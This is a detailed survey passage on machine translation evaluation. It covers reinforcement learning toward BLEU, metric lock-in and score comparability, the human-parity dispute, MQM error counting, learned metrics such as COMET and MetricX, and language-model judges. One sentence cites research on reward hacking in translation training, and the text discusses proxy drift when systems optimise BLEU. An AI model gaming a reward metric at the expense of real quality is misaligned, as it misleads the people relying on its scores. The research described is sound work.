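The raters saw no improvement from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences might be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too small for people to notice, or BLEU might not match what people perceive as quality. The result made them question whether reinforcement learning improved translations or only BLEU scores, and they left it out of their experiments on Google's own production data.

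In the table, the first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points above the phrase-based one. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would add about 0.14 to the rating, though this is only a rough guide because BLEU is unreliable for comparing different kinds of system. Google did not report how much the ratings varied. If the difference between the two neural systems' ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 from sentence to sentence, the average difference over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.045. A true gain of 0.14 would then probably have shown up, but a much smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

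Some of the BLEU gain also came from offsetting beam search's tendency to choose translations that are too short, a tendency shared by statistical systems without a word-count weight. Google corrected for this by adjusting scores for length and penalising translations that neglected part of the source. On the development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 without these corrections. With the corrections tuned for each network, it raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2, about half the gain. The researchers explained that reinforcement learning had already trained the network to cover the whole source sentence. That is a real improvement, but two extra terms in the search could achieve much of it.

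### Smaller gains on stronger systems

Many groups used the same German-to-English TED talks, so gains can be compared across several years. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) tested minimum risk training on both a weak and a strong network in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Wang and Sennrich (2020) applied it to a still stronger one in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. The studies prepared their data somewhat differently, so their gains are easier to compare than their scores.

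| Study | Method | BLEU before | BLEU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | MIXER, greedy search | 17.7 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, first network | Actor-critic | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| Edunov and colleagues, weak network | Minimum risk | 23.9 | 26.7 | 2.8 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, second network | Actor-critic with likelihood | 27.6 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| Edunov and colleagues, strong network | Minimum risk with likelihood | 32.2 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
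| Wang and Sennrich | Minimum risk | 34.7 | 35.2 | 0.5 |

Networks that started below 28 BLEU gained between one and three points, while those that started above 32 gained about half a point. On the larger English-to-French task, Edunov and colleagues gained 0.37 points, but only 0.2 after they improved the network's design. *Neural Machine Translation (2019)*, a survey of the field, likewise concluded that stronger systems were hard to improve with reinforcement learning.

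These small gains required a lot of computation. As with MERT's n-best lists, old candidates stop reflecting the network's current errors, so it has to generate new ones at every training step. Edunov and colleagues could process training data 26 times faster with a fixed set of candidates, but that reduced the gain on the TED talks from about 0.6 points to 0.2. They also found that adding the reference to the candidates, as Shen and colleagues had done, could destabilise training. The network could reduce the loss by giving low probabilities to nearly everything, as long as it gave the reference a slightly higher one.

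### Did the reward cause the gains?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether BLEU contributed to these improvements. They trained a German-to-English network with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

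Their explanation was that REINFORCE sharpens the network's probabilities. Suppose the top word has a probability of 0.9 in some context and every reward is 1. When the program draws that word, the update raises its raw score, from which the network computes the probability, by an amount proportional to 0.1. When the program draws another word, the update lowers the top word's score by an amount proportional to 0.9. The two effects cancel on average, but nine out of ten updates are increases. Training rarely visits the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the top word only gains. A sharper distribution can raise BLEU even when the rewards carry no information about which translations are good.

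Choshen and colleagues also argued that REINFORCE was too slow to correct most errors. In a simulation with a realistic vocabulary of about 30,000 word fragments, they gave the correct fragment a reward of 2, the ten most probable ones 1 and the rest 0. Within 100,000 updates, the correct fragment became the most probable only if it had started in second place. In their real network, when the correct fragment was not the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Minimum risk training had similar trouble in the simulation. They also proved that its sampled form does not maximise the expected reward. In an example with three possible outputs, the best parameter value is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

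Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*) replied that the earlier experiment had left the network little to learn, because its rewards came from data it had already trained on. They compared two German-to-English networks that were first trained by likelihood, one on TED talks and the other on WMT data. Both then received rewards for translating TED talks. The table gives their BLEU scores on new talks with beam search.

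| Further training on TED talks | First trained on TED talks | First trained on WMT data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training for BLEU | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| Likelihood training on the references | – | 29.4 |

A constant reward sharpened the second network's probabilities more than a BLEU reward did, but it did not improve the translations. The BLEU reward improved them a great deal, especially when the researchers subtracted the average reward, which made poor translations less probable. Minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of the gain from training the network directly on the reference translations. When the researchers made the first network's sampling more varied, its probabilities sharpened less and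 BLEU hardly changed. This also moved more of the correct words up from the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had feared was nearly impossible.

The two studies still differ on constant rewards, which added 0.4 BLEU in one and almost nothing in the other. But sharpening cannot explain all the earlier results. Shen and colleagues' networks differed by more than six BLEU points depending on whether the loss was BLEU or TER, so the content of the reward must have mattered. A half-point gain on a strong system is harder to interpret, because it could come from the metric, from sharper probabilities or from practice on the network's own output.

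### Fewer invented translations

Wang and Sennrich looked for an effect of exposure bias that BLEU might miss. Neural systems sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent sentences unrelated to the source, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers trained German-to-English networks on medical text and tested them on law, the Koran, film subtitles, and IT text such as software manuals. One network translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

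People checked 500 translations from each system on the unfamiliar text. Minimum risk training with a BLEU loss lowered the share of hallucinations from 35% to 29% for one network and from 33% to 26% for another. On medical text, BLEU barely changed and hallucinations were rare to begin with. BLEU also predicted hallucinations poorly. Before minimum risk training, the second network scored higher than the first did after it (11.2 against 10.2), but hallucinated slightly more often.

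To find out why the method helped, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the networks gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. After the first few words, the likelihood-trained network gave both about the same probability per word, so once it had started on an unrelated sentence, it could easily continue. Minimum risk training widened the difference, probably by making the network rely more on the source and less on its own previous words. The benefit seems to come mainly from training on the network's own output, so another reasonable sentence-level score might have worked too.

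### A weak optimiser or a robust metric

None of these experiments found that training for BLEU made translations clearly worse. Shen and colleagues' judges preferred the BLEU-trained network. Google's raters saw no difference even though BLEU rose, which shows a small amount of proxy drift.

This may be evidence that BLEU is a fairly safe reward. It compares each output with a reference for that sentence, so a network cannot earn a high score by producing the same text for every source. When a system still makes many gross errors, as Shen and colleagues' likelihood-trained network did, moving closer to the references will probably improve the translations too. But statistical systems had already raised BLEU by skipping words and by balancing long outputs against short ones, and thousands of scrambled versions of a sentence can have the same score.

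Weak optimisation better explains the lack of harm. REINFORCE and minimum risk training can only reward translations that the network samples, and a network trained on human translations almost never produces scrambled ones. Its likelihood training therefore protected it from the worst flaws in BLEU, much as the language model had protected statistical systems. Developers also often kept a likelihood term in the loss, and Google stopped training when BLEU on the development set levelled off. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) described the training as unstable, particularly with the deep networks and large datasets of real systems. On strong systems, the training added so little BLEU that the score and the quality had little room to diverge.

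Later work has applied the same methods to other rewards and networks. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations (2023)* used minimum risk training to study learned metrics, and *RIVAL (2025)* and *Mending the Holes (2026)* address reward hacking in reinforcement learning for translation with large language models. A convincing test of BLEU's robustness would need to raise a good system's score by a large amount and then have people rate the translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer came closest to such a gain, at nearly seven points, but their system started from a low score and they measured the gain only in BLEU.

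## Why the field kept BLEU for two decades

Most neural translation experiments between 2015 and 2020 reported a BLEU score, and few included human ratings. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) measured how common this was in 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. They searched the titles at six leading computational linguistics conferences for "MT" or "translation" and kept the papers that compared at least two systems, between 40 and 115 a year. For each paper they noted the metrics, any human evaluation and any significance test. They also noted whether the researchers had copied scores from earlier papers, whether the systems behind those scores had used the same data, and whether the researchers had used a standard scoring program.

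Researchers reported BLEU in 98.8% of the papers, and this share hardly changed over the decade. In 74.3% of the papers, they used only BLEU, with no second metric and no human evaluation. That share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, which implies about 71% for the years before. In the early 2010s, researchers more often added TER or METEOR.

During the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU. Of these, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the six conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Only two appeared in more than two papers: RIBES, which measures word order, and chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words. This is a case of metric lock-in, in which researchers keep using a metric because everyone else does, even after better ones are available.

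Researchers checked their BLEU scores less carefully over time. The share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Before 2015, researchers rarely compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers, but in 2019 and 2020 they did so in nearly 40% of papers. Researchers can't run a significance test against a copied score, because the test needs both systems' translations.

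Marie and colleagues showed why a large difference in BLEU can't replace a significance test. They took the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system and replaced its last sentence with one word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but a standard significance test found no significant difference. The test rescores the output on many random samples of the test sentences, drawn with replacement, and more than a third of these samples leave out the faulty sentence.

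### Reasons to stay with BLEU

Marie and colleagues suspected that researchers ignored new metrics mainly to keep their results comparable with earlier work. They did not survey researchers, but the rise in copied scores, most of them BLEU, supports their suspicion. Researchers who report BLEU can copy competing systems' scores from published papers, while those who report only a new metric have to rerun every system. Each new paper with a BLEU score makes BLEU more useful to the next researcher, even if everyone would be better off switching together.

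Reviewers sometimes enforced the convention of reporting BLEU. In a public collection of reviews from a 2017 conference, one reviewer was suspicious because the researchers "present only METEOR results and no BLEU." A single review cannot show how common this was. The suspicion was understandable, because researchers who choose their own metric can pick one that favours their system, and a shared default makes that harder.

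Backing from DARPA, NIST and China's national evaluation helps explain how BLEU became the standard, but not why it lasted. WMT's organisers ranked systems by human judgement and compared metrics every year, and 79 of the 108 new metrics came from those comparisons. Researchers could earn a publication by designing a metric, but not by using someone else's.

Software also helped keep BLEU in use, because developers usually ran MERT with it. Developers of neural systems still used BLEU in training. Even Marie and colleagues, when they trained networks for the 2021 study, computed BLEU on a development set at intervals to decide when to stop. But software cannot be the main reason the field kept BLEU, because neural systems do not need MERT and researchers relied on BLEU alone more often after those systems took over.

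The disappointing results of tuning to METEOR and TERp are an even weaker explanation. They gave developers a reason to keep tuning to BLEU, but developers could still tune to BLEU and report another metric as well.

Researchers also felt they knew what a BLEU point meant. Most papers called differences "small" or "large" as if everyone agreed on the scale. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested this intuition on 6,530 pairs of systems that people had rated for Microsoft. It estimated how often the system with the higher BLEU score also had the higher human rating, for a given difference in BLEU. A lead of 1.1 points corresponded to 65% agreement and 2.3 points to 80%. Agreement never reached 90%, however large the lead.

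These averages combine two different situations. A two-point lead meant about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55%, barely better than chance, when different teams had built the two systems. Developers could therefore reasonably trust their feel for BLEU in their daily work, where they compared versions of one system, but not when they compared their system with another group's, as they often did in published papers.

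Researchers had no comparable intuition for scores from newer metrics. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, exists in several versions with different scales. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, 80% agreement required a lead of 2.1 points with the 2020 version and 0.56 with the 2022 version. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) also notes that the 2020 version has no fixed minimum or maximum, which makes a single score very hard to interpret. The winning system also often depended on the metric. In 11 of the 21 translation directions at WMT that year, COMET's best system was not among those that BLEU and chrF ranked first.

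### Scores that only looked comparable

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, showed that BLEU scores were often not comparable, which matters if comparability was the main reason to keep the metric. BLEU counts matching tokens, so the score depends on how a program splits text into tokens, for example whether it treats "rich-text" as one word or two. It also depends on whether capitalization has to match and on how many reference translations there are.

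Post used several common BLEU settings to score a single system's output in twelve WMT 2017 translation directions. The highest and lowest scores differed by about one point on average and by 1.8 points for German to English, more than many published improvements. Adding a second reference raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3. Researchers often did not report their settings. Post checked seven influential papers and could not determine the settings used in four, including Google's 2016 paper. The popular WMT 2014 English-to-German test set also exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004.

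Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the test set so that users never handle the reference translations. It splits the text the way WMT's official script does and prints a short code that records every setting. Post pointed to research on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, where a shared scoring program had kept results comparable for decades.

Marie and colleagues used SacreBLEU to show how much common preprocessing steps could change a score. They applied the steps to the output of two WMT 2020 systems and to the references, without changing the translations themselves.

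| Processing of output and references | Japanese to English: BLEU | Japanese to English: chrF | Chinese to English: BLEU | Chinese to English: chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 0.536 | 36.6 | 0.653 |
| Lowercased | 26.9 | 0.549 | 38.2 | 0.664 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 0.541 | 37.1 | 0.653 |
| Tokenised, with standardised punctuation | 26.8 | 0.541 | 38.5 | 0.659 |
| Same, with more aggressive splitting | 27.8 | 0.541 | 39.5 | 0.659 |

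BLEU rose by up to 2.3 points for Japanese and 2.9 for Chinese. A researcher who compared a score from one row with a score from another could report a substantial improvement where there was none.

SacreBLEU spread slowly. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) examined 341 papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported BLEU scores. They found references to SacreBLEU in 183, and in 122 they could not tell how the researchers had computed the score.

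Standard scoring also cannot correct for differences in training data. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum length of training sentences for English-to-German networks from 120 tokens to 60, BLEU fell from 30.9 to 26.6. Researchers often discard long sentences and rarely mention it. In 38.5% of the papers from 2019 and 2020, researchers declared one method better than another even though the systems had used different data. Thirty-eight papers from those two years, or 17.4%, had all five problems: BLEU as the only evidence, copied scores, no SacreBLEU, no significance test and different data.

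### What lock-in cost

China's evaluations and the tests with Systran showed that BLEU clearly underrated rule-based systems, but they did not show that research on such systems would have flourished under a fairer metric.

Later evidence comes from back-translation, a method for using text that exists only in the target language. Developers train a second system in the reverse direction, have it translate this text into the source language, and add the resulting sentence pairs to the training data. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compared systems with and without this extra data. Professional translators rated the outputs without knowing which system had produced them. The ratings in the table are standardised, so zero is a rater's average score.

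| Direction | BLEU without back-translation | BLEU with | Human rating without | Human rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The translators significantly preferred back-translation in all four directions, while BLEU scores fell in three. Edunov and colleagues argued that back-translation makes output more fluent, and that BLEU did not reward this because human translations tend to be simpler and more standardised than original writing. Human judgement and BLEU also disagreed at WMT. In 2018, a Facebook system trained with back-translation ranked first by human judgement and sixth by BLEU. In 2019, another system that relied on the method ranked first by human judgement and eighth by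 BLEU.

Back-translation became a standard method anyway, perhaps because of what test sets happened to include. The table covers only sentences first written in the source language, but test sets also contained sentences translated into it from the target language. Back-translation raised BLEU by 5.7 to 10.1 points on these. WMT stopped including them in 2019. If it had done so earlier, researchers who relied on BLEU might well have abandoned a method that improved translations.

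Another automatic metric would not have helped much in this case. TER, METEOR and two newer metrics also showed little difference between the systems on sentences first written in the source language. The mistake was to rely on any automatic metric without human judgement.

The case that BLEU held back neural translation is weaker. In *Quality expectations of machine translation*, Way (2018) cited a study in which a neural system made about half as many word-order errors as its best statistical rival, and argued that neural systems' typical gain of about two BLEU points at WMT in 2016 seemed too small for such an improvement. But the neural system in that study led by more than five BLEU points. Way presented BLEU's bias against neural systems as a hypothesis, and neural systems replaced statistical ones within a few years while BLEU was still the main measure.

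In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) claimed that relying on BLEU alone had impeded the development of better models and led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy. They had human ratings of 4,380 systems evaluated at Microsoft between 2018 and 2021, and grouped the systems into 3,344 pairs. The table shows how often each metric favoured the same system as the human judges, for all pairs and for the 1,717 in which the judges' preference was statistically significant.

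| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with a significant human preference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| TER | 75.6% | 89.2% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

When the judges had a significant preference, BLEU picked the worse system about one time in eight and COMET about one time in 28. A company that used BLEU to choose between systems would therefore have made avoidable mistakes. It is harder to establish how much research BLEU held back, because researchers rarely publish ideas they drop after a disappointing score.

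COMET appeared only in 2020. BLEU was only about one percentage point worse than TER and chrF, which had existed since 2006 and 2015. If those figures also hold for earlier systems, switching to either metric would have prevented few wrong decisions, and staying with BLEU became a serious problem only once much better metrics existed.

Researchers also stuck, out of habit, to a questionable way of computing BLEU. The standard program pools n-gram counts over the whole test set, and only one of the 345 papers in Cavalin and colleagues' sample averaged sentence scores instead. On WMT 2023 data, the averaged score correlated with professional translators' error ratings at 0.78, and the pooled score at 0.43. One possible reason is that a single broken sentence can ruin a pooled score, as in the experiment with the word repeated 10,000 times, but can lower an average over 1,000 sentences by at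 most 0.1 points. The ratings cover just three language pairs in one year, so this result needs repeating.

### The case for BLEU

Post, despite documenting how carelessly researchers used BLEU, called it a boon to the field because it was fast and cheap.

Translations also improved while most developers were tuning to BLEU. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012 on a 100-point scale. Because the test sets differed, the researchers also had one newer system translate both and used its ratings to correct for difficulty. Quality rose by about ten points on average across seven language pairs, so the field was not just raising BLEU scores. Better models and more training data might have produced the same gain under another metric.

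The same study weakens the argument that human evaluation is too expensive. Graham and colleagues spent about $30 per system. That is too much for every small experiment but affordable for a paper's main comparison, yet most researchers still reported only BLEU.

After reviewing the 284 correlations, Reiter similarly concluded that BLEU was suitable for diagnostic use in machine translation, when developers check their own ideas, but not for judging other kinds of generated language or as the main evidence in a paper that one method is better than another. Lock-in led researchers to use BLEU in published comparisons too, where it was least reliable. Reiter also noted that the human ratings in these validation studies came from artificial settings. None of the studies measured whether translations helped real users, and Reiter suggested that companies with online translation services could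 publish such data.

### What researchers report now

In the most detailed recent count, Cavalin and colleagues examined 345 papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found BLEU in 98.8% of them, the same share as in the previous decade. COMET appeared in 10.4%, chrF in 8.4% and METEOR in 4.9%. The researchers included "BLEU" among their search terms, which may have raised its share slightly. They also combined all four years, so the figures could hide a rise in COMET towards the end.

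Other researchers described a faster change. In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues wrote that the field no longer had a default metric, although some people kept reporting BLEU because they understood its scale. The same year, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, called COMET the most popular family of metrics and estimated that almost 1,000 papers had used it. These accounts fit Cavalin and colleagues' count if researchers were adding COMET without dropping BLEU.

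The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from individual papers. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) refers to COMET's "current dominance" in ranking systems. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, switches its main metric from BLEU to COMET partway through, on the advice of Kocmi and colleagues. The 2026 results in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) include BLEU, a version of chrF and two neural metrics, including COMET. COMET seems to be becoming the default for comparing systems, with BLEU kept as a secondary score. BLEU and chrF also remain useful for the many languages that neural metrics do not cover.

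COMET already has some of the same comparability problems as BLEU. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers and found that in at least 50 (12%), the researchers did not specify which COMET model they had used. Scores also depend on the software version. With the same model and English-to-German translations, an outdated version gave 79.6 and a current one 83.7. For English to Chinese, the outdated version gave the higher score, 91.1 compared with 86.2. These differences are at least seven times the 0.56 points that correspond to 80% agreement with human judges. Zouhar and colleagues responded much as Post had, with a program called sacreCOMET that records the model and software used for each score.

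## How better human judgements and learned metrics displaced BLEU

To show that a new metric is better than BLEU, researchers have to compare both with reliable human judgements. By 2018 the judgements were in doubt, because neural systems had improved so much that raters who saw one sentence at a time often could not tell machine translation from human translation.

### The dispute over human parity

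In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The developers, Hassan and colleagues, defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of a system's output and their ratings of human translations. They had bilingual crowd workers compare English translations of a WMT 2017 test set with the Chinese source, sentence by sentence, and rate each on a 100-point scale. The ratings for the system and for a professional translation did not differ significantly.

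Two groups re-examined the claim that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators whether Microsoft's translation or the human one conveyed the source better. When the translators saw isolated sentences, they chose the machine version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, not a significant difference. When they saw whole documents, they chose the human version 52% of the time and the machine version 37%. Some errors are visible only across sentences, as when a system translates a company's name in two different ways.

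Toral, Castilho and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English news, and translated text is easier to translate than original writing. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than Microsoft's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

Members of both groups then co-wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They attributed the parity finding to the choice of raters, the missing context and how the human translations were produced. They advised evaluators to hire professional translators as raters, show them whole documents and use texts originally written in the source language. Microsoft had followed normal practice, so the criticism also applied to the ratings that the field used to rank systems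 and validate metrics.

### Counting errors instead of giving grades

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested a stricter method on a large scale. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator reads the translation in its document, marks each error, and labels it with a category and a severity. The translator doesn't give a grade. A formula adds up the penalties:

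- 5 points for a major error, such as one that changes the meaning
- 1 point for a minor error
- 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error
- 25 points for a passage so bad that nobody can pick out individual errors

Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment's penalty runs from 0 (perfect) to 25.

In an invented example, the German sentence "Der Minister lehnte den Vorschlag am Dienstag ab" has the reference translation "The minister rejected the proposal on Tuesday."

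| Translation | Errors | MQM penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister accepted the proposal on Tuesday. | "accepted" (major) | 5 | 0.59 |
| The minister rejected the proposal at Tuesday | "at" (minor), no full stop (minor punctuation) | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| On Tuesday, the minister turned down the proposal. | None | 0 | 0 |

BLEU ranks these translations in exactly the wrong order. The third scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and the first scores highest because it differs from the reference by only one word. BLEU scores for single sentences are unreliable in general, but MQM scores don't have this problem.

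Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to the output of the best WMT 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers, who had placed several machine systems above some of the human translations. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

The same data changed how researchers saw metrics, because some automatic metrics that use pre-trained neural networks agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. For years, researchers had rated metrics lower for disagreeing with crowd ratings, and in some of those cases the metric may have been right. From 2021, the WMT metrics task collected its own MQM ratings from professionals.

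MQM takes a lot of expert time, so WMT later adopted a lighter version, error span annotation (ESA), for most languages. Judges mark errors as minor or major without naming a category, then score the translation from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

### Harder tests for metrics

Even with better human ratings, the usual test of a metric, its correlation with those ratings, could make a poor metric look excellent. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that this correlation depended heavily on which translation systems researchers included, and especially on outliers.

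One very bad system can inflate a metric's correlation with human judgements. Suppose four good systems have average human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and metric scores of 32, 30, 31 and 31. Pearson's correlation is −0.32, so the metric is useless for choosing among them. Adding a terrible system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 10 raises the correlation to 0.99, but the metric is no better at choosing among the good systems, which is the choice a developer faces. BLEU's first validation had a similar weakness.

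Mathur and colleagues proposed looking at pairs of systems instead. They counted how often a developer who required a given lead in a metric would accept an improvement that human judges could not confirm, and how often the developer would reject one that the judges considered real. Requiring a smaller lead reduces wrong rejections but increases wrong acceptances.

In 2021 Kocmi and colleagues applied the same idea to 2.3 million human judgements collected at Microsoft and found that COMET picked the better of two systems more often than BLEU did. The result was especially convincing because COMET had been trained on WMT ratings, which were separate from Microsoft's data. They recommended COMET as the main metric, with chrF for languages that COMET does not cover, and advised against BLEU. From 2021 to 2023, WMT compared metrics by the same measure, pairwise accuracy, the share of system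 pairs for which the metric and the human judges rank the same system higher.

### How a learned metric works

Rei and colleagues at the translation company Unbabel published COMET in 2020. It takes as input the source s, the system's translation h and the reference r.

COMET first passes each text through an encoder, a neural network that turns words into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers trained to predict hidden words in text from about 100 languages. This training gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, even in different languages. COMET can therefore treat "turned down" as close to "rejected" and compare an English translation directly with a German source.

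The encoder produces a vector for every word fragment at each of its layers. In a step called pooling, COMET takes a weighted average over the layers and then an average over the fragments. Each text is now a single vector, with 1,024 numbers in the large version. COMET combines the three vectors into one long list:

x = [h, r, h ⊙ s, h ⊙ r, |h − s|, |h − r|]

Here ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The last four parts describe how the translation resembles and differs from the source and the reference.

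A small network then converts x into a predicted score ŷ. Developers train it on N translations that people have rated, minimising the average squared difference between the predictions and the human scores y:

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

They also adjust the encoder during this training. The 2022 version, COMET-22, was trained on WMT direct assessments from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection of ratings (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Many of those ratings came from the kind of rater that Freitag and colleagues found unreliable. The metric can still be more reliable than the raters, probably because their individual mistakes largely cancel out over many thousands of ratings. However, COMET can also learn mistakes that most raters share, since those do not cancel out.

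BLEURT, which Google researchers published the same year, does not use the source. It encodes the translation and the reference together as one input, so the network can compare them word by word. Because human ratings were scarce, its developers first altered millions of Wikipedia sentences and trained the network to predict several automatic scores for them, including BLEU. They then trained it on WMT's human ratings.

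MetricX, also from Google, predicts a penalty on MQM's scale from 0 to 25, so lower scores are better. For the 2025 version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open language model, on public WMT data. They used direct assessments first, then a mixture of direct assessments and MQM penalties. Because WMT had both kinds of rating in 2025, they also labelled each input with the kind to predict.

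Quality estimation (QE) metrics score translations without a reference. CometKiwi, the QE counterpart of COMET, encodes the source and the translation together and predicts a rating from them. A company can therefore score translations as users request them, when no human translation exists. But the metric has to infer from the source what a correct translation would contain, which is much of the difficulty of translating.

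### "Stop Using BLEU"

Freitag, Rei and colleagues, who organised WMT's 2022 metrics task, subtitled their report "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". They had professional translators use MQM to rate translations from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. The texts came from news, social media, online shopping and customer chats, to address the worry that learned metrics might only work on news, the main source of their training ratings. They also added translations that systems had chosen with the help of metrics. Such translations are particularly hard for metrics to score.

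| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, WMT 2022 |
|---|---|
| MetricX | 85.0% |
| BLEURT | 84.7% |
| COMET-22 | 83.9% |
| chrF | 73.4% |
| BLEU | 70.8% |

The learned metrics were ahead in all four kinds of text. The organisers recommended that researchers use neural metrics trained on human ratings instead of BLEU and other overlap metrics. But all three translation directions involved widely used languages with plenty of rated translations, so the results could not show whether the advice held for other languages.

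### Language models as judges

In 2023 Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate a translation from 0 to 100, given the source and, optionally, a reference. With GPT-4 and a reference, it reached 89.8% pairwise accuracy on the 2022 data, higher than any metric in the table, without training on translation ratings.

Developers have since tried many prompts. One 2025 entry from Charles University in Prague had the model give seven marks for qualities such as accuracy and fluency before an overall score. Another, TASER, used OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which works through a problem before answering. More elaborate prompts are not always worthwhile. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six strategies and chose a prompt that asks GPT-5.4 for a score without naming errors or giving reasons. They turned reasoning off and sent up to 20 segments at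 once to save money. Scoring WMT's 2026 test data still took 68 million tokens (word fragments) of input and 11 million of output.

Language models give more consistent scores than people do. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), developers at the Chinese company Tencent had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric, Tencent's own language-model judge. But scores from repeated runs of one program usually vary less than scores from ten different people, and a program can make the same mistake consistently.

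Tencent's other comparison is more useful. Experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them, and the developers counted how often TransRubric and each annotator preferred the same translation in a pair as the experts. TransRubric agreed with the experts on 59.9% of pairs. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, though three of them did better than TransRubric. These low figures suggest that the translations were hard for everyone to tell apart.

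### The 2025 surprise

WMT's 2025 evaluation was much harder than its 2022 evaluation. It covered 16 translation directions, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. The organisers used a program that predicts difficulty to select hard texts, and the segments were as long as paragraphs. Each evaluator, whether an ordinary metric or a language model, had to score the output of about 20 systems per direction.

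Lavie and colleagues measured system-level agreement with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they calculated one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores. The pair contributes

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. If the human ratings give p = 0.02, strong evidence that the first system is better, and the metric gives p = 0.30, the pair contributes 0.72. A metric therefore loses credit for being too uncertain or too confident, even if it favours the right system. At the segment level, the organisers counted how often the metric and the judge agreed on which of two translations of the same text was better, or that they were equally good.

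The table gives averages over the 14 directions that had references.

| Evaluator | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | Reasoning model with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Language model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
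| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
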